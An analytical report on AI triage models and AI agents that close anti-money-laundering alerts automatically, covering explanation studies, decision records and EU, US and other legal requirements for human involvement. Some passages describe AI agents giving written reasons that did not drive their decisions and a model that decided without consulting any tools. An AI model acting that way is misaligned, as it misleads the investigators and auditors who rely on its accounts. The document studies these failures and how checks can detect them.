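The contrast is smaller when the investigator is in a hurry. A note that reads "seasonal business, no concerns" also relies on what is usual for cafés and gives no error rate. But the investigator could have asked for the till records, and the bank can require her to.

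The Dutch Banking Association accepts that people justify decisions with narratives, while a model provides only features and their relative importance. It concludes that banks must focus more on showing that the model works well overall and on strong governance. That is a reasonable way to defend 40,000 closures as a whole. But if the police ask about one of them, the bank can say only that the alert resembled a group in which nearly all were harmless, and that it had decided to accept closing the few that were not.

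Explanations can also point to the wrong evidence even when a model correctly detects laundering. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data, where the true laundering schemes are known. A model analysed a network of accounts and transfers, and a separate program picked out the parts of the network that had most influenced each prediction. On average, these parts had a 21.4% overlap with the real scheme, measured as the items in both sets divided by the items in either. If the two sets were the same size, about a third of the items in each would match. The comparison methods scored 1.0%, so the explanations were far better than chance, but an investigator who followed them would still have spent much of her time on the wrong transfers.

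### Experiments with fraud analysts

Even an imperfect explanation might help an analyst notice a mistake. The two older experiments with an online merchant's fraud analysts, described in the previous section, also tested this. The three analysts first reviewed orders with only the fraud score, then reviewed other orders with the score and an explanation. Each explanation showed six features, with those that raised the score in red and those that lowered it in green.

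The researchers compared three methods. SHAP calculates Shapley values. TreeInterpreter follows an order through each decision tree and credits each question with the change it makes to the prediction. LIME makes thousands of small changes to an order, records how the score changes and fits a simple formula to the results.

| On screen | Jesus and colleagues: correct decisions | Seconds | Amarasinghe and colleagues: correct decisions | Share of fraud caught | Seconds |
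|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 51% | 45 | 82% | 49% | 51 |
| Score and SHAP | 60% | 46 | 82% | 38% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 | 81% | 41% | 66 |
| Score and LIME | 59% | 50 | 83% | 39% | 58 |
| Score and random features | not tested | | 83% | 39% | 56 |
| Score and irrelevant details | not tested | | 81% | 30% | 62 |

In the 2021 test by Jesus and colleagues, analysts were less accurate when they saw the score. Adding explanations appeared to recover much of the lost accuracy, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and accuracy stayed below the 62% that analysts reached without the score.

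In their 2022 test, Amarasinghe and colleagues included two kinds of sham explanation, one listing random features and the other listing details that could hardly matter, such as the seconds in the time of the order or the last two digits of an internet address. The real explanations slowed the analysts without measurably improving their decisions, and the shams did about as well. Analysts caught a smaller share of fraud with every kind of explanation than without one, but each condition included only about 75 fraudulent orders and the differences were not statistically significant.

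Real explanations made the analysts more confident. They were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with these explanations, compared with 24% with only the score. They rated the sham explanations much lower, so they could tell good explanations from bad ones, but this didn't lead to better decisions. In interviews afterwards, they asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features related to the company's past decisions.

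The methods also differed in which features they listed as important. On the 2021 orders, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared only 53% of their listed features, although both were explaining the same model. LIME listed the same feature in about 90% of its explanations. A bank that changes its explanation method may therefore give a different reason for the same closure.

Both experiments are several years old, and the analysts always saw the explanations last. The researchers tested lists of features for online orders, whereas newer systems can write a paragraph or trace the money.

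### What newer studies add

Analysts seem to prefer these newer formats. OCBC first showed its analysts charts of Shapley values, which they found slow to interpret. According to *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, the bank then used a language model to describe the ten largest contributions in a short text, and analysts reported that this made alerts easier to assess. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals gave higher ratings to explanations that followed a path between accounts than to lists of features. Neither study shows that analysts made better decisions, and the fraud experiments give good reason not to treat high ratings as evidence that they did.

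Two studies found performance benefits, though on quite different tasks. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) gave some of 14 securities regulators automatically generated evidence reports on companies that might be exaggerating their use of AI. These regulators detected 28 percentage points more of the true cases than colleagues with standard tools and worked 43% faster. But the reports also included the software's findings, so the study can't separate the value of the explanation from that of the detection. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments that did separate them. Explanations reliably helped people spot fake hotel reviews, but their value was very different when people judged the sentiment of a text.

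Explanations may be most useful when they give the analyst something to check. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) found that analysts looking for connections between crimes often compared the AI's suggestions with their traditional analysis of the offender's behaviour. A bank analyst can similarly check the August pattern against last year's deposits. However, there seems to be no study of whether any explanation helps people find wrongly closed financial-crime alerts.

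### The written reasons of AI agents

An AI agent explains a closure in full sentences, which can look much like an investigator's note. The language model produces this explanation by predicting plausible words, as it does all its text, and the explanation may not describe what determined the decision. An agent could close the café owner's alert mainly because the word "café" appeared in the file, then write that it had compared the deposits with previous years.

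OCBC's system has a simpler task, because its language model only describes a score that another model has already calculated. Reviewers can check the description against a list of how much each factor actually contributed to the score. In a review of 20 confirmed mule accounts, they gave the best of three language models 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The three models' errors included overstating contributions tenfold. If an agent makes the decision itself, there is no list of contributions to check its reasons against.

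*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* proposes a way to check an agent's reasons against evidence. The system first collects a small set of evidence on the alert and gives each item an identifier. The evidence includes transactions, customer details, bank policies and similar past cases. The language model must cite these identifiers for its claims and list any missing or contradictory evidence. Another program checks that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match, and sends the text back for correction if they don't.

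The system then runs counterfactual checks by changing something in the case and running the language model again. For the café owner, it might remove the record of last August's deposits. If the model had relied on that record, it should stop citing it and be less likely to close the alert. If it still cites a "seasonal pattern" and closes the alert, that reason probably didn't drive the original decision. The system can also add a series of deposits just below €10,000 and check whether the recommendation changes.

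All the results come from synthetic data. The main data set contains 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions, generated by a statistical model of confidential records from the bank Spar Nord. The researchers also used a simulator that inserts known laundering patterns among ordinary payments. They trained on the oldest alerts, tested on the newest 20%, and compared three versions of the system.

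| | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With evidence and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious alerts escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Citations to an item that existed | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that the cited evidence supported | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Appropriate response when key evidence was removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
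| Errors in amounts, dates or thresholds | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Invented bank policies | 14% | 5% | 2% |

Most of the improvement in citations came from giving the model evidence to cite. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language model used on its own, because it had no policy documents to quote. The counterfactual checks made the most difference to how the model responded when evidence was removed. Even with these checks, the model failed to respond appropriately in about a quarter of the tests, and 12% of its sentences were not supported by the evidence they cited.

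These results are promising for a first test but don't justify closing alerts without review. The best version failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts, although it may have marked some of them for monitoring instead of dismissing them. The researchers built the policy library and the past case notes themselves, so the evidence was probably tidier than a bank's. They acknowledge that synthetic data may not capture real operations and that experienced investigators should also judge the reasons.

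A counterfactual check also has limits. If the café's tax returns would justify closure even without last August's deposits, the agent could reasonably keep its decision when the deposits are removed. An agent that responds correctly to every change may still be wrong about the customer, because a launderer who imitates a seasonal café has supplied the evidence the agent relies on.

Every check also means running the language model again, so the paper suggests scoring all alerts first with a method that needs little computing, and using the full procedure only for the riskiest or most ambiguous ones. That saves computing time, but the lowest-scoring alerts, which a bank is most likely to close automatically, would get the least explanation.

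A bank can settle for auditability, which *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) defines as the ability to reconstruct which model outputs, evidence and decision rules contributed to an outcome. This doesn't require anyone to know how the language model reached its answer. The paper also explores whether disagreement between an agent and a statistical model can identify cases for human review. If the agent would close an alert that the triage model gives a 20% probability of fraud, a person should probably look at it, even if the agent's reasons are convincing.

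### The argument for a simpler model

The bank could avoid much of this difficulty with a model that people can read directly, such as a scorecard that gives fixed points for each of ten features. The scorecard would show how the score was calculated, so nobody would need a second method to explain it. An auditor could recalculate the café owner's score by hand, and an investigator who thought that tax payments earned too many points could say so.

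The usual objection to simple models is that they miss more crime. Jesus and colleagues state that simple models generally predict much less accurately than complex ones. In the test by Shahbazi and colleagues, the network model reached an average precision of 65% across all levels of recall, against 38% for boosted trees with the same features. But boosted trees are also too complex to read, and the data were artificial, so the test is weak evidence of how a well-designed scorecard would perform at a bank.

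A less accurate model also doesn't have to miss more suspicious alerts, because the bank can use it to close fewer alerts. Suppose the complex model lets the imagined bank close 40,000 alerts with 200 mistakes, while the scorecard makes 200 mistakes in closing 30,000. If the bank uses the scorecard and closes only those 30,000, it misses no more than with the complex model but has 10,000 more alerts to review. At 20 minutes each, that is about 3,300 hours of work, or two full-time analysts. In the synthetic test in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, simple threshold rules escalated 78% of the suspicious alerts, slightly more than the best AI system, but only 18% of the alerts they escalated were suspicious.

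The main drawback of the simpler model is therefore the extra analyst time it requires. The bank could still miss crime if those two analysts would otherwise have been investigating better leads. A bank with a severe backlog therefore has a stronger case for the complex model than one with spare staff.

Finance professionals interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions and, within those limits, were willing to accept a model that was somewhat harder to understand. That order is sensible, but a bank should measure how much accuracy it would lose on its own alerts before assuming that a simpler model is not accurate enough. Some useful improvements are easy to explain, such as the counterparty counts that Eddin and colleagues added to their model. The Dutch Banking Association recommends removing features that add little, which makes a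 model easier to interpret and reduces the personal data it uses.

### What customers can find out

Customers learn far less than anyone else in the table. Anti-money-laundering laws generally forbid tipping off, which means revealing to a customer that the bank has reported them. A launderer who learned of a report could move the money before the police acted.

Disclosing a closed alert would cause problems even if the alert led to no report. If the bank told customers whenever it closed an alert about them, a customer who heard nothing after an unusual deposit could infer that the alert was still open. Details of the model would be even more useful to an offender. Counterfactual explanations, which identify a small change that would have altered a decision, help people who are refused loans, but a launderer could use them to avoid detection. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* therefore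 recommends restricting these explanations to authorised analysts.

EU data protection law gives people a right to ask what an organisation does with their data, but it allows exceptions. The Dutch Banking Association says the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, explicitly limits what banks must disclose to individuals. According to the regulation's recitals, the explanatory statements that precede its articles, access to information about suspicious-transaction reports would seriously undermine the fight against money laundering.

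In 2024, the District Court of The Hague ruled on a request for this kind of explanation in a case involving the online bank bunq. An association that represents banks reads the ruling as confirming that a bank's anti-money-laundering duties can outweigh an individual's request for a detailed explanation of its models. The association has an interest in a broad reading, but even its own wording, that the duties "can" outweigh the request, leaves room for other results in other cases. It also says that the right level of transparency is still under discussion and that the case law is still developing.

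The new regulation leaves the customer an indirect route. She can ask the data protection authority to check whether the bank processed her data lawfully, and she can go to court. The authority should be able to tell her that it has made the necessary checks and whether the processing was lawful. She may therefore learn that the bank broke no data protection rules without finding out whether there was an alert about her or why the software closed it.

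## What should the record of an automatic closure contain?

A bank may have to return to a closed alert years later. Suppose the imagined Dutch bank's software closes the café owner's alert in August 2027, and the police ask about the account in September 2029. An investigator who opens the old alert needs to find out what the bank knew at the time, which system made the decision, who had allowed the system to make it, and whether the same information would lead to the same decision again. An auditor or a supervisor's examiner would want to know much the same.

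If the record reads only "closed, low risk", she can't answer any of these questions. The deposit will still be in the ledger, but staff will have updated the customer's file since the alert was closed, and the developers will probably have replaced the model.

### A sample record

The table shows a fuller record. Its last column compares each field with the European Union's *Article 77 Record retention* (2024), part of the anti-money-laundering regulation that applies from July 2027. Under this article, banks must keep a record of how they assessed a transaction, including the information they considered and the result, whether or not they reported the transaction.

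| Field | Entry for the café owner's alert | Does Article 77 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and rule | Alert of 17 August 2027, from the rule for cash deposits above €10,000 | The deposit, yes; the rule, not expressly |
| Data as they stood | €12,000 in cash on 16 August; €11,400 the August before; no deposits just below €10,000; all other feature values at 02:10 | Yes |
| Known data faults | None | Not expressly |
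| System | Triage model 4.2, feature program 9.1 | Not expressly |
| Score and cut-off | 2.6%; the software closes alerts below 3% | Not expressly |
| Reasons | Similar deposits every August (−3.1 points); customer is a café (−2.5 points) | Not expressly |
| Approval | Closure policy 12 of 2 June 2027, for retail cash alerts and model 4.2 only | Not expressly |
| Result | Software closed the alert at 02:11; nobody investigated; no report | Yes |
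| Human check | None before closure; not in the quarterly sample | Yes, if a person reassesses the activity |
| Reopening | 4 September 2029, after a police request; link to the new assessment | The new assessment, yes |

Recording the fields that Article 77 doesn't expressly require is good practice, and some of them take almost no effort to record. The approval field, for example, lets an auditor search for every closure that fell outside the policy, such as a trade alert that the software closed under an approval for retail cash.

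The data behind the closure need the most care. If the record merely links to the customer's current file, an investigator reviewing a 2027 closure in 2029 will see what the bank knows in 2029, and may blame the software for missing a fact that nobody had in 2027. If someone has since corrected an error in the file, a bad closure can also look reasonable. Article 77 lets banks keep references instead of copies, but only if nobody can alter the information and the bank can provide it to the authorities immediately. This rules out a link to an editable customer profile but could allow a link to a permanent ledger entry.

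The record should also distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed. "No deposits just below €10,000" is reassuring only if the program checked the account, which it couldn't have done if the cash data hadn't arrived that night.

The record should state the result just as precisely. According to Oracle's product manual *Using the Auto Closure Rules Widget*, the company's preset rules can close an event without classifying it as a true match or a false positive. Any bank would be sensible to record such closures separately from false positives. If the café owner's closure is archived as a "false positive", developers may later train a model on it as though an analyst had cleared the account.

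It is not entirely settled that a closure by software is an "assessment" under Article 77. The term refers back to Article 69 of the same European Union regulation, which requires banks to assess customers' transactions against any relevant information they hold. A bank could argue that its software only filtered the alert and did not assess it. The bank would then need no record under Article 77, but it would have to explain how it had met the duty to assess, so keeping the record is safer.

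The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) published draft guidelines in June 2026 and expected to finish them by the end of the year. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, banks could automatically close only cases in which automated analysis had found no sign of suspicious or unusual activity and no other material risk. They would have to document their monitoring properly and follow a documented validation process when they materially changed its logic. For the café owner's alert, the bank would need to be able to show that model 4.2 had been through that process.

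### Reconstructing a decision and reproducing it

An investigator can reconstruct a decision by working out from the records what happened, or reproduce it by running the same system on the same inputs and checking whether the result is the same.

The bank can do both with a triage model. The model's scoring is fixed arithmetic, so running version 4.2 on the saved feature values should produce 2.6% again, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. If it produces 6%, something in the record is wrong. Perhaps a different version was running that night, or someone changed the data afterwards.

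Getting the same score when the model is rerun confirms that the record is accurate, but not that the closure was right. A model that fails to detect laundering through trade invoices will fail again on every rerun, so the investigator still has to look at the account.

Reproduction also takes more upkeep, because the bank has to preserve the model, the program that computed the features and the software that both run on. Reconstruction requires only readable records. If the bank eventually has to give up one of the two, it should give up reproduction, because no one can tell from a score of 2.6% alone who approved the cut-off.

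### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent's decision depends on more than a fixed list of features, so its record needs more fields. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, recommends recording the agent's instructions, model, settings and available tools. The log should also include the exact terms and result of each tool call (a request the agent makes to another program, such as a search for cash deposits), any errors and retries, the agent's answer, and how the surrounding software interpreted it.

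In Khatchadourian's tests, when the software couldn't find a valid decision in an agent's answer, it entered a default, and the logs didn't mark which decisions were defaults. For alerts, the default was "investigate", which is fairly harmless. If a bank made it "close", a garbled answer would close the alert and the closure would look deliberate, so the record should mark defaults. Some logs also listed a randomness setting of zero, although the request to the model didn't include that setting. A bank should therefore log the request it actually sent.

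Khatchadourian distinguishes two ways to run an agent again. In a live rerun, the agent repeats its searches on current data. By September 2029 it would find two more years of deposits at the café, so a different decision might reflect the new data and reveal little about the original closure. In a controlled replay, the agent gets the saved results of its old searches. If it requests something it didn't request in 2027, such as the café's expected turnover, there will be no saved result, so the bank has to decide in advance how to handle such requests.

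An agent may also reach different decisions on the same alert when nothing has changed. Khatchadourian analysed repeated runs on invented transaction alerts. The agents could check sanctions lists, a customer profile and a risk score before choosing to escalate, dismiss or investigate an alert. Each model had 50 alerts, except Gemini Pro, which had 44.

| Model | Runs per alert | Same decision in every run | Same sequence of tools in every run |
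|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 44% |
| Gemini Pro | 3 | 68% | 41% |
| Gemini Flash | 3 | 68% | 66% |

The models with eight runs had more chances to give inconsistent answers, so the comparison is biased against them. An agent that gives its usual answer nine times in ten will give the same answer in all three runs on 73% of alerts, but in all eight runs on only 43%. All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Still, on up to a third of the alerts, the recorded decision depended partly on which run a bank happened to use.

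Different tool sequences are often harmless. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same set of tools on every alert and varied only their order or how often it used each one. Identical decisions don't necessarily show that a model investigated the alert. A seventh model, Granite 3.3, gave the same recorded decision in all eight runs on every alert without looking anything up.

Some models give the same output for the same input much more reliably than others. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) compared five models on financial tasks such as summarising documents and writing database queries, using 480 runs. Under identical settings, with randomness set to zero, two small models were perfectly consistent, while a model with 120 billion parameters was consistent only 12.5% of the time. Two differently worded summaries may lead to the same decision, so these figures don't directly show how often an agent would change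 its decision to close an alert. But a bank can't assume that setting randomness to zero makes an agent repeatable.

The investigator should therefore run the agent several times. If it would close the café owner's alert in 70% of runs, a single rerun will probably close it too, which would make the agent look consistent. Ten reruns would all close it only about 3% of the time.

The model that closed an alert may no longer exist when someone reviews the closure. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) warns that a supplier can update a language model without telling its customers. The paper advises insurers to fix the exact version they use, repeat their tests after any change, and record the version and settings with every output. A bank can do the same, but it can't rerun a version the supplier has withdrawn unless its contract guarantees access.

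Suppliers may also keep their methods secret. AMLA's draft would have banks obtain enough information from a supplier to oversee, challenge and explain its tool. The Electronic Money Association, a trade body, asks AMLA in its *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) to clarify that this doesn't require access to source code, model parameters or training data. That is reasonable for reconstruction, because the investigator can read what the agent retrieved and wrote without knowing how the model works, but reproduction would still depend on the supplier.

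### Reopening closed alerts

A technical fault can affect thousands of accounts, not just one as in a police request. Suppose the bank discovers in March 2028 that cash machine deposits were missing from its data for 20 days the previous August. At 40,000 closures a year, the software closed about 2,200 alerts in that time. If each record contains the feature values and the model version, the bank can add the missing deposits, score the alerts again with the same version and reopen those that now score 3% or more. Without these records, it would have to rebuild the data for every alert, and couldn't be sure which closures the fault had caused.

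A test like this could also help with a dispute over AMLA's draft, which would require banks to document data problems that "materially affect monitoring outcomes". The Electronic Money Association complains that "materially" is undefined. Rescoring doesn't define it, but the bank can use it to find out whether the fault changed 3 of 2,200 closures or 300.

When a bank reopens an alert, it should add a new entry and leave the old one unchanged. Khatchadourian gives similar advice about retries by agents, because a later success can otherwise obscure the earlier attempt. The new entry should include the reason for reopening, the new facts and the date the bank learned them. In the United States, that date may start the 30-day limit for filing a SAR. The bank should also send the investigator's verdict to the developers, so that the next version of the model isn't trained to treat the mistaken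 closure as correct.

### The US answers of October 2025

US banks face lighter demands. On 9 October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four other federal agencies said in joint answers to questions about SARs that there is "no requirement or expectation" under the Bank Secrecy Act (the main US anti-money-laundering law) or its regulations for a bank to document a decision not to file a SAR.

According to the same answer, a bank that chooses to document these decisions anyway needs to record only what its own internal rules require. Those rules should reflect the bank's risks and give it a reasonable way to spot and report suspicious activity. The agencies expect a "short, concise statement" to be enough in most cases, though a bank may want to explain more in a complex investigation.

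FinCEN encouraged such documentation in 2006 but never required it, so the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's description of this as a reversal of longstanding guidance is a little strong. In practice, though, banks had come to treat the documentation as expected, according to an article on Mondaq. John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for this area, acknowledged banks' complaints about an "increasingly onerous level of documentation", according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*.

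The argument for less paperwork is a good one when people have to write the records. At FinCEN's estimate of 25 minutes per decision, the imagined bank, if it were American, would spend about 1,200 hours a year documenting the 2,900 alerts that deserve investigation but don't lead to a SAR. FinCEN wants banks to spend that time on work that gives law enforcement critical information.

This argument hardly applies to software, which can save its inputs, version and score without taking any of an analyst's time. Thin records also do more damage when software makes the decisions. Reviewers could still investigate a sample of closed alerts from the ledger and find that some were wrongly closed, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was missing data, a badly chosen cut-off or an unapproved version. The bank therefore wouldn't know what to fix or which other alerts to reopen.

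It is also unclear how far the answer covers automatic closures. It concerns the decision not to file a SAR, which in FinCEN's outline comes after a bank has turned an alert into a case and reviewed it. Software that closes an alert at the first stage ends the process before anyone has considered filing a SAR. A bank could plausibly argue that if it needn't document a decision not to file after an investigation, it needn't document a routine closure before one, but the agencies didn't address this. They stated that their answers change no existing legal requirement, so a US bank still needs controls reasonably designed to find suspicious activity. A bank that has no record of what its software closed, or why, will find it hard to show that it has such controls.

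### How long to keep the record, and how much

In the EU, banks must keep the record for five years after the customer relationship ends, not five years after the alert is closed. If the café owner keeps the account until 2040, the bank must keep the 2027 record until 2045. Authorities can extend this by up to five years in individual cases if an investigation or prosecution requires it. Few banks will be able to run an 18-year-old model, which is another reason to make the record readable without the model.

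The bank must also be able to find the record quickly. Under the European Union's *Article 78 Provision of records to competent authorities* (2024), it needs systems that let it answer the authorities' enquiries "fully and speedily". It normally has five working days to answer the financial intelligence unit, which can cut this to less than 24 hours in urgent cases. The joint US answers set no retention period for the notes a bank chooses to write.

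The long European retention period conflicts with data minimisation, the data protection principle that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. Of the 40,000 alerts the imagined bank closes each year, 39,800 have an acceptable explanation. The bank will still keep details of these customers' income, tax payments and contacts, perhaps for decades.

Privacy First (2026), a Dutch campaign group, wants AMLA to drop every documentation duty that goes beyond the regulation. It argues that banks collect too much data for fear of fines, and quotes a Council of Europe committee's 2023 warning that firms may share more data "just in case". The group even considers automated crime detection unlawful at present, a view AMLA plainly doesn't take in its draft. But its concern about excessive collection applies especially to AI agents, because an agent can read a customer's whole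 file in seconds.

Banks have to solve this by limiting what the agent considers, because Article 77 forbids them to redact the records they keep. If the agent needs only two years of cash deposits and the café's expected turnover, the bank should give it access to those and not to the owner's card payments at a pharmacy. Once the agent has taken the pharmacy payments into account, they are part of the assessment, and the bank has to keep them until five years after the owner leaves the bank. It must then delete the personal data, including any copies in the agent's logs, unless another law or an authority requires it to keep them longer.

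## What does the law require a human to do?

In the sample record, software closed the café owner's alert at 02:11 and nobody investigated. None of the main anti-money-laundering laws in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong or Singapore seems to forbid this outright. They require a bank to monitor its customers and report its suspicions, and mostly let it choose how. But each law sets conditions. Supervisors add more through guidance, which doesn't bind a bank as a law does but influences how supervisors judge it.

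| | May software close an alert that nobody has read? | Binding condition that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, from July 2027 | Yes, on the most natural reading, unless the closure also relaxes the checks on the customer | The bank must assess activity against all the relevant information it holds |
| United States | Yes | The bank must have reasonably designed controls and report what it has reason to suspect |
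| United Kingdom | Probably, unless the alert is an employee's report of a suspicion | A nominated officer must consider every such report |
| Hong Kong | Yes, and the supervisor has described a bank that does it | The bank must examine unusual transactions that have no apparent purpose, and write down its findings |
| Singapore | Probably | Much the same as in Hong Kong |

### The decisions listed in Article 76

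Article 76(5) of the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, allows banks to make decisions through automated processes, including AI systems. It sets three conditions. The system may use only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, the checks a bank makes on who its customers are and what they do. Customers may obtain an explanation of a decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report to the financial intelligence unit. And some decisions must be "subject to meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result. These are decisions to:

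- enter into a business relationship with a customer, or refuse to enter into or maintain one
- carry out an occasional transaction for a customer, or refuse to
- increase or decrease the extent of due diligence on a customer under Article 20.

The list doesn't include closing an alert, filing a report or deciding not to file one. It is complete, since it contains no "such as" or "in particular". An occasional transaction is a one-off for someone with no continuing relationship with the bank, so a deposit by an account holder doesn't count.

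The article covers "any decision to enter or refuse to enter into or maintain a business relationship", which might include decisions to keep a customer as well as decisions to drop one. Closing an alert does not appear to be such a decision, because when software closes the café owner's alert, the bank hasn't considered whether to keep him. Someone could cite the word "maintain" to argue that a person must approve every closure, but by that reasoning the bank would also be deciding to keep the customer on every day it did nothing.

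A better objection is based on Article 20, whose due diligence measures include ongoing monitoring of a customer's transactions. One could argue that software that closes alerts unread reduces that monitoring. The bank could answer that it decides how closely to monitor the café owner when it sets his risk level and chooses the rules for his account, and that closing an alert is one outcome of that monitoring. The bank's answer seems stronger, because the objection would also require a person to intervene whenever a transaction fell below a rule's threshold. But no court can have settled the point, because the article doesn't apply yet.

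The answer changes if closing an alert also changes something else in the customer's file. According to the Dutch Banking Association, Dutch banks are moving from reviewing customers at fixed intervals to reviewing them when something happens, such as an alert. Suppose the software closes the café owner's alert, lowers his risk rating and cancels a review planned for October. The bank has then decreased the extent of its due diligence, and Article 76 requires meaningful human intervention in that decision. A bank can avoid triggering this requirement by letting the software close alerts but change nothing else in the file.

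The association's paraphrase of Article 76 is broader than the text. Under the paraphrase, any automated decision needs meaningful human intervention if it relates to "e.g." profiling, a business relationship, the blocking of a transaction or an adjustment of due diligence. The "e.g." implies that these are only examples, but the regulation's list is complete. The paraphrase also extends the rule on occasional transactions to blocked transactions in general, and it treats profiling as a decision, whereas the regulation mentions it as a type of automated process.

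Under the paraphrase, a bank might well need to involve a person in every closure. The association doesn't seem to draw that conclusion, because the same chapter describes models that close obvious false positives while staff do random checks. A cautious bank could adopt the broader paraphrase as its own policy, but the regulation doesn't require it.

The condition about data may restrict AI agents more than the list of decisions does. Transaction monitoring falls under the due diligence chapter, so the bank may use data on the café owner's deposits, but warnings that banks exchange through an information-sharing partnership fall under a different chapter. An agent that closed or kept open an alert because of another bank's warning might therefore be using data that Article 76 doesn't allow for automated decisions.

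The condition about explanations makes an exception for decisions in relation to a report, but a closed alert leads to no report, so a customer might claim a right to know why the bank closed it. Article 73 prevents this by forbidding a bank to tell customers that it is assessing or has assessed their transactions for suspicious activity, whatever the result.

### The duty to assess

Article 69 requires a bank to assess its customers' activity against "any relevant fact and information" that it knows or holds, even where Article 76 doesn't require a person to be involved. This duty falls on the bank and not on a particular employee, so software can arguably carry out the assessment.

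But this is a high standard for a triage model that reads a fixed list of features. Suppose a branch employee has noted that the café was closed for building work all August. The bank possesses that fact, but a model that can't read notes hasn't assessed the deposit against it. An AI agent could do better under this article if the bank gives it access to the note.

Article 69 also requires banks, where necessary, to prioritise their assessments according to the urgency of the activity and the risks affecting their country. They may therefore assess some alerts later than others, but a shortage of staff isn't one of the listed factors. Prioritised assessments must still be done eventually, so a bank that never reads its lowest-ranked alerts would have to argue that the score was itself the assessment.

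The regulation requires the bank's compliance officer to send the bank's reports to the financial intelligence unit, but nobody has to approve a decision not to report. If software wrongly closes an alert, only the people the bank has chosen to check such decisions can catch the mistake.

According to CMS's summary, AMLA's draft guidelines would add a stricter test for automatic closure: automated analysis must have found no sign of suspicious or unusual activity. On a strict reading, this would rule out most automatic closure, because an alert exists only when a rule has found something unusual. On a more practical reading, the test applies to the analysis done after the alert, so the August pattern could clear the café owner's deposit.

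Even then, a triage score doesn't fit the test well, because a low score means that few such alerts deserve investigation, which is different from finding no sign of suspicion in this one. A bank could more easily meet the test by combining a low cut-off with specific conditions, such as an established seasonal pattern and no deposits just below €10,000. The final guidelines won't be law in the way the regulation is, but supervisors will assess banks against them.

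### A Dutch ruling on data-driven methods

National laws apply until July 2027. The Dutch Banking Association points out that the Dutch central bank's published good practices include an institution that uses AI and models for part of its monitoring. The central bank and the online bank bunq had earlier disputed how far a bank could replace traditional methods with data.

Bunq relied largely on data analysis and on monitoring how customers used their accounts, rather than questioning each new customer at length about why they wanted an account and what they earned. The Dutch central bank considered this inadequate. In October 2022, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, sided with bunq on much of this. It found that Dutch law required a bank to understand the purpose of the relationship but did not prescribe how, and that the central bank had not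 shown that bunq's method failed to achieve this. The tribunal agreed with the central bank on other points, including bunq's checks on where some politically exposed customers had got their money.

The case concerned checks on customers, not the closing of alerts, so it doesn't establish that a bank may close alerts unread. It does help a bank answer the objection that software is unacceptable simply because people used to do the work. The bank still has to show that its method works, which for closed alerts means investigating a sample. The court interpreted the Dutch law that the EU regulation will replace, so the ruling's value after July 2027 is uncertain.

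### Data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The decision to close the café owner's alert is solely automated, but it has no obvious effect on him. He keeps his account and his money, and the bank doesn't contact him.

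It is harder to say whether Article 22 covers an alert about a pensioner's transfers to a fraudster. If software closes the alert and she loses her savings, the closure has arguably affected her significantly. The bank would answer that the fraudster caused the loss and the software merely failed to prevent it. Article 22 was written with refused loans and online job applications in mind, and its drafters probably didn't consider people harmed because software found nothing wrong.

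Even a decision with significant effects can lawfully be made without human involvement if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. The Dutch Banking Association reads the anti-money-laundering regulation as a legal ground for automated decisions. This reading is reasonable because Article 76 permits such decisions and lists safeguards.

A bank can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm what the software proposes. In one German case, a lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

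By the same reasoning, a triage score could be the real decision at a bank whose analysts almost always follow it. This matters little when closing an alert doesn't affect the customer, but much more when a high score keeps an alert open and the bank eventually ends its relationship with the customer.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement counts only if it is more than a "token gesture" and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines interpret the GDPR, but courts may well use them as a starting point for Article 76, which doesn't define "meaningful human intervention". An analyst who approves 400 proposals a day, at about a minute each, would have trouble meeting the guidelines' standard even if her name were on every decision.

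### The AI Act's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties, including human oversight, on systems it classifies as high-risk. An annex lists the high-risk uses. The entry most relevant to banks covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. No entry covers a bank's monitoring for money laundering.

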